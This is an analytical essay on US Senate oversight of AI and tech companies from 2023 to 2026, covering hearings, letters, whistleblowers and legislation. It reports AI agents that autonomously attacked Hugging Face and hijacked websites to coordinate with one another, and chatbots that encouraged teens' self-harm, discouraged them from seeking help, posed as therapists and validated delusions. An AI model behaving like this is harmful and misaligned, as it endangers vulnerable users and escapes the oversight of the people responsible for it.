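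The hearing took place on 31 January 2024, eight weeks later than planned, and all five executives came. Citron, Spiegel and Yaccarino testified under subpoena after what the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce January 2024 Hearing with Five Big Tech CEOs* called "repeated refusals over weeks". The companies' statements suggest that some of these were disagreements over dates rather than outright defiance. The subpoenas secured the executives' testimony without the Senate having to vote on contempt.

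It is less clear how much senators learned. In the hearing's best-known moment, Hawley asked Zuckerberg whether he would apologise to the families in the room, and Zuckerberg stood up, turned round and did so. That could not have happened by letter, but senators learned nothing from it about how Meta's products worked or who had decided what. Hawley wanted to know those things about Meta's chatbots in 2025.

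### The chatbot companies, 2025

Hawley's investigation began a month before the chatbot hearing. In August 2025 the press reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which allowed "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges with children. Meta confirmed that the reports were accurate and withdrew the passages. On 15 August Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg as chair of the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, telling Meta to preserve its records and to produce documents by 19 September. The letter, which appears in Senator Hawley's office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), asked for:

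- every draft and final version of the standards;
- a list of the products they governed, with the guidelines for enforcing them and all the controls meant to protect minors;
- safety reviews, test reports and incident logs that mentioned minors, sexual role-play or self-harm;
- what Meta had told users, advertisers, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors;
- documents showing who had decided to change the standards, when and why.

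Hawley's request was good mostly because it was narrow. He named a document that Meta had admitted having, so Meta couldn't plausibly claim not to know what he meant. The last item in the request would also have answered a question that a chief executive can easily dodge at a hearing by saying someone else handled it.

Hawley held the hearing on 16 September, three days before those documents were due. He told the hearing that he had asked Zuckerberg to come or send a representative, and pointed out that nobody from the companies was at the table. "They don't want any accountability," he said, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. Blackburn raised the possibility of a subpoena.

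Two days later Hawley sent document demands to Character.AI (a company whose chatbots play characters), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. He wanted all their communications about their chatbot policies by 17 October (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). An annex to each letter listed the detailed requests, and companies worried about trade secrets could negotiate a confidentiality agreement. In the letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) wrote that the recent testimony had widened the investigation. He told the companies that the subcommittee expected full cooperation and that Congress would "not look the other way", but he did not mention a subpoena in the letters.

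The same announcement confirmed that Zuckerberg had declined to testify, but gave no reason. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the demand it received, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). On 30 September Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate's health and education committee, sent Altman another demand, about teenagers who had killed themselves after using AI platforms. Cassidy (2025) wanted answers by 15 October, two days before Hawley's deadline.

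It is unclear how much any of the five companies gave Hawley, and no subpoena seems to have followed. A general weakness of document demands is that outsiders may be unable to tell a company that produced ten thousand pages under a confidentiality agreement from one that sent a two-page reply, unless the chair publishes something.

Democratic resistance probably doesn't explain the lack of a subpoena. Durbin was ranking member of both the full committee and Hawley's subcommittee, had signed the 2023 subpoenas, and wanted people to be able to sue AI companies. If Hawley wanted a subpoena, he had to persuade Grassley. Hawley may also have decided that a public demand was enough.

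### OpenAI and the 16 questions, 2026

A year later Hawley took up the Hugging Face breach from a different committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, where he chairs a subcommittee that deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. In a letter that became public on 10 September 2026, he gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the breach and OpenAI's response. He also asked for a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

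OpenAI had already published a long technical report in late August, but Hawley complained that the company had blacked out many important details. He also called it reckless that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. He objected that the outside investigators, from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what came after it. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions, which a company's own report is least likely to contain.

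Other senators also wrote to Altman at the time. In a letter dated 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit. He set a deadline of 24 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models.

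OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied to the senators' inquiries through the press. He called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This was the same report Hawley had just complained about.

OpenAI had given House Democrats a similar answer. On 10 August a group led by Greg Casar of Texas sent the company 23 questions, with answers due on 24 August. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but as members of the minority they couldn't compel anyone, as Stanciuc reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). On 31 August OpenAI told Casar and a colleague, Doris Matsui of California, that it was building a way to shut its systems down automatically,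 but it did not provide the logs of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Those logs would have let others check the company's account. For many of the other questions, OpenAI referred them to a conference talk, a blog post, the outside assessments and its technical reports, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office.

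Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. This hearing also fell just before the documents were due, this time by one day. Hawley said he had invited Altman and Altman had declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The company also cited "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers, and said it looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation.

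The complaint about notice is reasonable, because five days, including a weekend, is very little time to prepare a chief executive for questions under oath about a complicated incident. But in the statement Roll Call quoted, OpenAI offered neither a later date nor another official, whereas X had at least sent the committee its availability in 2023. OpenAI could fit in dozens of meetings, so it was not short of time for Congress, and it seems more likely that it preferred to talk without a transcript.

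OpenAI's legal position, which it didn't mention, may have mattered more than scheduling. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) had told the company to preserve its records because it might have broken state and federal law. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The chatbot companies had a similar problem in 2025, when all three parents who testified had sued at least one of them. Opposing lawyers can use an executive's sworn answers in court, so a careful lawyer would tell any client in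 this position to decline a voluntary invitation.

A pending lawsuit does not excuse a witness from a subpoena, though. Harry Sinclair, an oil magnate, refused to answer a Senate committee's questions in the 1920s partly because the same matters were before the courts. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1929, and he went to jail. A witness can still refuse to give answers that might incriminate him personally, but a company has no such right.

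Hawley had more power to compel Altman than he'd had with Zuckerberg. Under the Homeland Security subcommittee's rules (Congressional Record, *U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census Rules*, 2025), its own chair can issue a subpoena if the ranking member approves or doesn't object within two working days. If the ranking member objects, the subcommittee can still authorise the subpoena by a vote. The leaders of the full committee must then get two more working days' notice, unless they waive it or the chair certifies that the matter is urgent. The ranking member, Andy Kim of New Jersey, said at the hearing that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

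The late invitation removed most of this advantage. If Kim had agreed to a subpoena on the Friday the invitation arrived, the ordinary notice period would have run until Tuesday, leaving Altman a day at most. Hawley could have started earlier, since he had opened his investigation more than two weeks before, or subpoenaed Altman for a later hearing.

OpenAI does not seem to have published any answers to the 16 questions. Its only known subpoena over safety that autumn came from the Federal Trade Commission. Hawley will lose his chairmanships when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. The next chair can pursue his questions or drop them, so a company that expects the change has a reason to answer slowly.

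### What each side loses

When an executive declines to appear, senators lose the chance to follow up in person. In May 2023, Ossoff followed up when Altman tried to put off an answer. If senators send a letter instead, lawyers can spend several weeks drafting the reply without interruption. Senators also lose the written questions for the record that normally follow an appearance.

This loss is real but easy to exaggerate. The executives who appeared in 2023 were often vague about the most important questions, such as who should pay for harm, and senators mostly did not press them. Meta's records of its decisions or OpenAI's logs would probably have helped the investigations more than an appearance by Zuckerberg or Altman. Senators could also have questioned executives better after reading the documents, but Hawley held both of his hearings before the deadlines he had set for the documents.

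When executives decline to appear, their companies lose the chance to put their own account on the hearing record. No company witness attended the chatbot hearing to explain the products' safeguards or dispute the parents' testimony. On 30 September 2026, the senators' account of what OpenAI's agents had done came largely from Chris Painter, the president of METR, whose investigators had seen only part of what happened. Altman was not there to correct any mistakes Painter may have made.

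In practice this seems to do companies little harm. OpenAI's statements ran in the same news stories as Hawley's accusations, and a spokesperson's email carries almost none of the risk of sworn testimony. An absence can also help the senator who issued the invitation. Hawley could say that the companies were hiding, which is a simpler message than an hour of careful answers from Zuckerberg was likely to produce. Hawley invited Altman five days ahead, which suggests that he may not have been counting on Altman to accept.

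## Former employees, artists and authors as witnesses

When a chief executive won't come, senators can still call people who used to work for the company, who are suing it, or whose work and voices its products can copy. Blumenthal, Hawley and Blackburn chaired five hearings of this kind between September 2024 and September 2025. Three were about AI: one with former insiders of AI companies, one on deepfakes and one on copyrighted books. The other two were about Meta. The April 2025 hearing concerned Facebook's dealings with China, with AI as a side issue, and the one on 9 September 2025 concerned virtual reality. Both still provided background for Hawley's chatbot hearing a week later, because former employees had by then twice that year accused Meta of hiding what it knew.

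### Insiders of OpenAI, Google and Meta

The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists four witnesses for 17 September 2024. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when she and other directors removed Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching how people might understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell was a former Google researcher, and David Evan Harris had worked on election safety and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

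To test what executives had promised the subcommittee, Hawley read out Altman's 2023 statement that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release, brings in outside experts for reviews and audits, and builds in safety monitoring. He asked Toner whether that was accurate. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press, she said it was possible to describe the company's activities accurately that way, but the question was how much was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Altman's description would fit a safety team that helped to design a product from the start, but also one that got the product a couple of weeks before launch and had to do what it could.

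Toner's answer is more useful than a flat denial because it suggests that senators in 2023 asked for the wrong kind of promise, one a company could keep without changing much.

Toner gave two examples of safety processes that failed under commercial pressure. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event, although people inside the company had worried that it couldn't fully keep its safety commitments in time. The press had already reported both stories, and Toner said confidentiality obligations limited what she could add.

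Saunders had more to report first-hand. He said that for long periods, security holes at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said OpenAI often promised customers a release date before working out how much safety testing would fit. He also said its newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Amodei had warned the same subcommittee about that kind of danger 14 months earlier. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but doubted it would be ready in time.

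Saunders gave sworn, firsthand testimony that was specific enough for OpenAI to deny. But he brought no internal documents (the attachment to his statement was an open letter), and no senator asked him when the security holes had existed or whether OpenAI had closed them.

Harris and Mitchell explained why safety staff have so little influence. Harris said someone once told him that they never joined teams like his because nothing happens when the work succeeds, so they would have nothing to show at a performance review. Mitchell agreed that safety staff are promoted more slowly, so fewer of them reach jobs where they could change a company. Harris also repeated a joke he knew from at least two of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies, and each company only needs to outrun one competitor because the bear eats the slowest.

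Harris told the subcommittee that Hugging Face, which then employed his fellow witness Mitchell, still hosted copies of an image generator whose training data had included images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell, who was testifying in a personal capacity, said she hadn't known and asked to follow up with him. Senators had not found this out themselves, and it would probably not have come up without Harris on the panel.

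The senators were also too trusting about the witnesses' histories. Blumenthal said that all four had left AI companies because of concerns about safety. But Google had dismissed Mitchell in 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been gathering evidence about Google's treatment of a colleague, Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job after a dispute over a research paper. This doesn't make Mitchell's testimony wrong, but a senator could have asked about it.

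When Blumenthal asked for predictions near the end, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. Toner had earlier told Hawley that whether OpenAI was doing enough depended on how fast its research went, and that she had serious concerns if the company's boldest forecasts were right. Progress since then has been much closer to the bold forecasts than to the cautious ones. Saunders had also warned of AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face less than two years later.

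Saunders said that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed it. Anyone who refused would lose all their equity. The press had exposed these terms four months before the hearing. Altman said then that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity clause, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams on Meta and China

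Hawley's hearing of 9 April 2025, "A Time for Truth", had one witness, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. "I saw Meta executives repeatedly undermine U.S. national security," she said in an opening statement that CBS News obtained. She accused the company of working with the Chinese Communist Party to enter the Chinese market and of building an $18 billion business there (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*, Associated Press).

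The best-documented part of Wynn-Williams's testimony concerned Guo Wengui, a critic of the Chinese government whose Facebook account the company restricted in 2017. Colin Stretch, then Facebook's general counsel, had told an earlier Senate hearing that the decision followed from company policy. According to TechSpot, internal notes acknowledged Chinese pressure and described the action as necessary "to get the party's cooperation". Wynn-Williams called Stretch's answer a lie. The notes seem to contradict it, though they don't by themselves show that he knew about them.

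Her claims about AI were weaker. She said that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI from as early as 2015, and she linked those briefings to Chinese military models built on Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model. But Meta released Llama in 2023, six years after she left, and Chinese developers could download it without a briefing, like anybody else.

Meta called her testimony false and detached from reality, and said that it doesn't operate its services in China. The month before she testified, it had persuaded an arbitrator, a private judge the parties to a contract agree to use instead of a court, to bar her from promoting her memoir. Lima-Strong reported that Hawley told the hearing Facebook had "stopped at absolutely nothing to prevent today's testimony". The next day, in a letter published by Senator Hawley's office (2025), he asked Zuckerberg to testify at a "Part II" of the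 hearing. That second hearing does not seem to have taken place.

The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again, accusing Meta of using arbitration to gag Wynn-Williams in retaliation for her testimony (*Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta*, from his office). Grassley also wrote to Zuckerberg that year. He cited a lawsuit which alleges that Meta sent someone to a festival in Wales to watch Wynn-Williams. He had also received a letter alleging that Meta had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his office and the committee. Grassley invited Zuckerberg to tell him if he disputed these allegations. If the firings happened as alleged, they matter more to the committee than anything about China, because current employees are best placed to tell senators what a company is doing now.

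### Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act

On 21 May 2025 Blackburn's subcommittee heard testimony on AI-generated copies of people's voices and faces. The main witness, the country singer Martina McBride, said in her written testimony, *Statement of Martina McBride* (2025), that each of her recordings holds "a piece of me that is individual and unique", and she asked for a law against cloning voices without consent. *Country Music Icon Martina McBride Appears Before Senate* (2025), from the RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, lists the other witnesses as the RIAA's head, Mitch Glazier, and representatives of Consumer Reports, YouTube and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

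The hearing mostly served to promote a bill, the NO FAKES Act, whose sponsors include Blackburn, Klobuchar, Chris Coons of Delaware and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Lima-Strong explained that it would give people a property right over AI-generated replicas of themselves and let them have unauthorised copies taken down. A person could license the right, and heirs could hold it for up to 70 years after that person's death. The bill exempts uses such as news, commentary and parody. A platform that removes a replica promptly after a complaint would generally not be liable for it. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. The NO FAKES Act would cover much more, including fake songs and endorsements.

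McBride's testimony was personal and did not rely on leaked files, but the problem needed little proof. Earlier that year, Consumer Reports had tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective way to check whether the speaker had consented. None of those companies testified. YouTube did, and it supports the bill, so the hearing was less confrontational than the others.

That agreement deserves some suspicion, because takedown on request suits large platforms, which already have systems for copyright complaints. The stronger objections come from groups outside the music and technology industries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues that platforms will remove lawful parody because removing it is safer than defending it. The subcommittee had no witness whose main job was to make that case. The bill does not seem to have become law by late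 2026.

### Pirated books

Hawley's hearing on 16 July 2025 concerned alleged theft by AI companies. The witnesses included the novelist David Baldacci, the lawyer Maxwell Pritt and Michael Smith, who studies information technology and marketing at Carnegie Mellon University (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Too Big to Prosecute?*, 2025). Pritt told senators that AI companies had probably committed the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in American history (*Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt*, 2025). He said they had taken hundreds of terabytes of data, including at least 12 books by members of the subcommittee.

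Pritt's firm represented authors suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, so he was not neutral. But the lawsuit also gave him a source of evidence that Saunders and Toner lacked, because a court can make a company hand over its internal messages. Klobuchar cited filings from the case in a written question to him. They showed that Meta had talked to several companies about licensing books and research papers, then decided against it because it would be "unreasonably expensive" and "incredibly slow" (Pritt, *Written Answers to Questions for the Record*, 2025). Klobuchar pointed out that Meta had made more than $60 billion in profit the year before.

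The evidence of harm to authors was weaker. In a question to Baldacci, Klobuchar cited his figure that authors' median income had fallen by 42% in a decade, and asked how AI threatened them further (Baldacci, *Questions for the Record*, 2025). The figure matches an Authors Guild survey comparing 2017 with 2009. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so AI can't have caused that fall. AI may well make things worse, as Baldacci argued, but the figure shows only that authors were already struggling.

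Meta had no witness at the hearing, but it argued in court that training a model on books is fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Three weeks before the hearing, the judge in *Kadrey* had ruled for Meta on that point. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general. In the same week as that ruling, another judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion.

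Hawley said that if a huge corporation could take an author's work, hide it and profit from it without breaking the law, "we need to change the law", as IPWatchdog reported in *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* (2025). Within a week, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent.

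### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, the witnesses on 9 September 2025, were both former Meta researchers. They told Blackburn's subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm on its virtual-reality platform, including psychological harm to children and women, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025).

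During an interview with a family in Germany, a teenage boy told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that Meta then had the recording deleted. *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (Serino, 2025) also describes this allegation. The two researchers belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given Congress thousands of pages of internal documents, so senators had evidence beyond their testimony.

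Before the hearing, Meta's spokesperson, Dani Lever, said in *The Washington Post* that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. She also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information they collect from such children without a parent's verified consent.

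Blackburn then used the questions for the record to ask the company's accusers whether its statement was truthful. Savage (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that "Meta was not truthful." In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) called the replies "dishonest, at best" and said that they followed a public-relations playbook he had seen many times in his six years at Meta. This is a sensible way to get an absent company's defence into the record, but it gives the accusers the last word. Lever's point about privacy law needed an answer from a lawyer, or from whoever ordered the deletion.

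Eight days later, Blackburn and colleagues from both parties asked Zuckerberg for all of Meta's internal research on the safety risks to users under 13, and for its procedures for reviewing research proposals (*Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025).

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

At the 2024 hearing, Toner explained why an AI researcher might keep quiet even without a gag clause. Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that a company is breaking the law. Few laws govern AI development, so an employee who sees a reckless but legal decision has to guess whether any statute applies. The employee might decide, for instance, that the problem is financial enough for the securities regulator, and later learn that it wasn't. Saunders asked for protection that covers serious risks to society as well as suspected crimes, and for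 a clear point of contact in government.

On 15 May 2025 Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would do most of what Saunders wanted. It would forbid companies to punish people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology, like those Saunders described at OpenAI. The second is a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The failure to respond is the important part of this definition because it covers conduct that no other law forbids.

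The bill covers current and former employees as well as independent contractors. They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get back their job and double their lost pay, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. Companies could not make workers sign these rights away. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's announcement of support for the bill, criticized severance and nondisclosure agreements for deterring people from coming forward.

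In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think that the bill meets most of the requirements for a strong law, but that it might not protect evaluators whom a company contracts to test its most advanced models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The omission of state law matters a good deal because Congress has passed so few AI rules.

Five of the bill's six sponsors sit on the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions because it concerns employment. Grassley has no power to schedule a markup there. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chair, Cassidy, in support of the bill. Legisletter's page showed no action after the referral when it was updated in June 2026, and the bill does not seem to have moved since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless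 both chambers pass it first. In the House, a discussion draft of a much larger AI law also has a section against retaliation (Representative Obernolte's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The question of protection became urgent again on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

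Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable without seeing the messages.

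Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. This conclusion is unsurprising, since Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and is one of Gitau's co-authors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists.

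The Senate Judiciary Committee does not seem to have responded publicly, although its chair had written a bill for people in roughly this position. The midterm elections, less than four weeks away, may be part of the reason. Another insider, Jacob Coxon, was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. He had quit Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

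Grassley's bill might not have saved the three researchers' jobs even if it had been law, because it protects warnings to the government and to an employer but not to a third party such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak over what he told METR, he would have had to show that the company had really dismissed him for something he had also told his managers or an official.

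## The chatbot hearing of 16 September 2025: who spoke and what senators asked

Three parents testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 16 September 2025, followed by two specialists. The parents drew on messages between their sons and the chatbots and on what they had learned by suing the companies, whereas the Meta researchers who had appeared a week before were insiders. Lima-Strong called the session lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of chatbots.

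### The parents

A mother of four from East Texas spoke first, under the name Jane Doe. She had sued Character.AI, its founders and Google the previous autumn but had never discussed the case publicly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, she said her son downloaded Character.AI's app in 2023, when Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months the sociable teenager became paranoid and withdrawn. He had daily panic attacks, stopped eating and washing, and harmed himself. She and her husband had already limited his screen time, set parental controls and kept him off social media.

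When Doe read her son's chats, she found sexual messages, including some that mimicked incest, and replies that blamed his parents for his distress and discouraged him from asking for help. He also read that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

Doe also said that after she sued, Character.AI argued that her son had accepted its terms at 15, and that those terms required private arbitration instead of a court case and capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company also made him give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the staff treating him. In written answers that her lawyers signed a few weeks later, Doe (2025) reported that the company had questioned him for no more than ten minutes. By then the arbitrator had decided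 that the arbitration clause did not bind him, and the case was going back to court to start there, ten months after she filed it.

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, lost her son Sewell Setzer III to suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. She said chatbots on Character.AI had groomed him sexually, posed as romantic partners and falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was an AI and that he should talk to a person. Garcia's lawyers had read messages he wrote in the minutes before he died, but she had not, because Character.AI called them confidential trade secrets. The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote, but the court in her case had so far rejected that argument.

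Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, spoke about his son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. Raine and his wife, Maria, had thought ChatGPT was a study tool. They searched Adam's phone for signs of bullying and instead found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. By their count, it had mentioned the subject 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Raine said it had told Adam it knew him better than his brother did. When Adam wanted to leave a sign that might lead his family to stop him, it told him not to. Raine also accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat its competitors.

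All three accounts came from one side of pending lawsuits.

### The specialists

Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, explained in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that the group and a Stanford mental health laboratory had tested chatbots using accounts that posed as teenagers. He criticised Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, most strongly. It responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations in which testers clearly raised suicide or self-harm, and it brought the subject up again in later conversations without prompting. When Common Sense Media sent Meta the results, it heard back only from the company's crisis communications team.

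In his statement, Torney also criticized ChatGPT and the version of Google's Gemini meant for teenagers. When testers described symptoms of psychosis, both chatbots encouraged the delusions.

Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (APA), who had warned the full committee about social media in 2023, told the subcommittee that teenagers are unusually sensitive to approval and not yet good at stopping themselves. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything, he said, gives them approval without the minor quarrels from which people learn empathy and compromise. He also raised the subject of chatbots built into toys for infants and toddlers, which no senator took up. He worried that these toys might interfere with children's attachment to adults while recording what goes on at home.

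The five asked for overlapping things, some in the room and some on paper.

| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Jane Doe | Testing and outside certification before release; a children's online safety law; recall of defective products; the right to go to court instead of arbitration |
| Megan Garcia | Age verification that keeps under-18s off chatbots; testing before release; publication of companies' own research |
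| Matthew Raine | A guarantee from OpenAI that ChatGPT is safe, or the withdrawal of GPT-4o; mandatory testing; real penalties; testimony from Altman |
| Robbie Torney | Age assurance and no AI companions for under-18s; liability for harm to children; mandatory testing and reporting of failures; no federal override of state laws |
| Mitch Prinstein | Reminders that a chatbot is not human; a ban on posing as a licensed professional; independent testing; privacy protection by default; money for research and for AI lessons in schools |

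The witnesses all wanted testing before release, but they disagreed about whom the rules should protect. Garcia and Torney wanted to keep minors away from the products. Raine said he wouldn't want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old the way one spoke to his son, so a ban for under-18s would not address his complaint. The reminders and school lessons Prinstein proposed only make sense if children keep using chatbots. A senator drafting a bill would have to choose between these approaches, but nobody asked the witnesses to debate them.

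### Hawley and the posters

Hawley spent his first seven minutes on Doe. He began by establishing that she had done everything parenting experts recommend, which countered the idea that stricter parenting would have prevented the harm. Then he showed posters quoting her son's chats. In one, the chatbot attacked the family's Christian beliefs. In others, it described self-harm as a secret between friends and discouraged the boy from showing his parents his injuries.

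Hawley asked Doe whether her son had ever harmed himself before, the only question of the afternoon that bore directly on cause and effect. Doe said he never had, and that the first injuries dated from the time of those messages. That is relevant evidence, though a lawyer for the other side would have asked what else was happening in the boy's life.

Hawley's method of questioning led to a mistake about money. He asked Doe whether the company had tried to force her into arbitration and then "offered you 100 bucks", and she said that was correct. But her written statement had described a contract that capped liability at $100, which is an argument about the most the company could owe, not an offer to settle. Durbin then called it outrageous that the company would "suggest 100 dollars", and Blackburn called the offer a slap in the face. The cap is harsh even when described accurately. A company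 witness, or a staff member with her written statement, could easily have corrected the mistake.

### Durbin and Blumenthal

Durbin wanted to know what a parent should look out for. Prinstein first explained how praise affects the adolescent brain, and Durbin told him, "I'm looking for the warning signs." Prinstein said that any sudden change in behaviour, and certainly any self-harm, was a reason to see a licensed professional. When Durbin asked whether self-harm was an early sign, Prinstein replied that a child who had started was probably already far into severe distress. Durbin then turned to the parents.

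The parents' answers, which described changes in their sons' behavior, were more useful. Doe's son shut himself in his room and wouldn't hand over his phone at night. Garcia's son lost interest in hiking, fishing and his little brothers, and his grades fell. Raine said Adam had avoided him for the last 30 to 45 days, and he had assumed Adam was angry with him. All of these changes can also appear in teenagers who are unhappy for other reasons, or in ordinary teenagers. Doe added that when she took her son to a psychologist, she met disbelief that a chatbot could do such harm.

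Durbin ended by saying that Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, and arguing that companies would change "if you put a price on this conduct". Earlier in the hearing, he had described his long campaign against tobacco companies, which he credited with helping to cut smoking among schoolchildren from 25% to under 5%.

Blumenthal argued that AI should be treated as a product, like a toaster or a car. Companies tell the courts that a chatbot is a service, so that product liability law won't apply. He compared blaming the parents to selling a car with defective brakes and then telling the driver who hit a tree to be more careful. Prinstein extended the comparison, saying the companies had jammed a stick on the accelerator.

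The car analogy is good for deciding who should pay, but less useful for deciding what counts as a defect. Engineers can measure how fast a car stops, but nobody at the hearing proposed a similar measure for a chatbot's replies to a distressed teenager.

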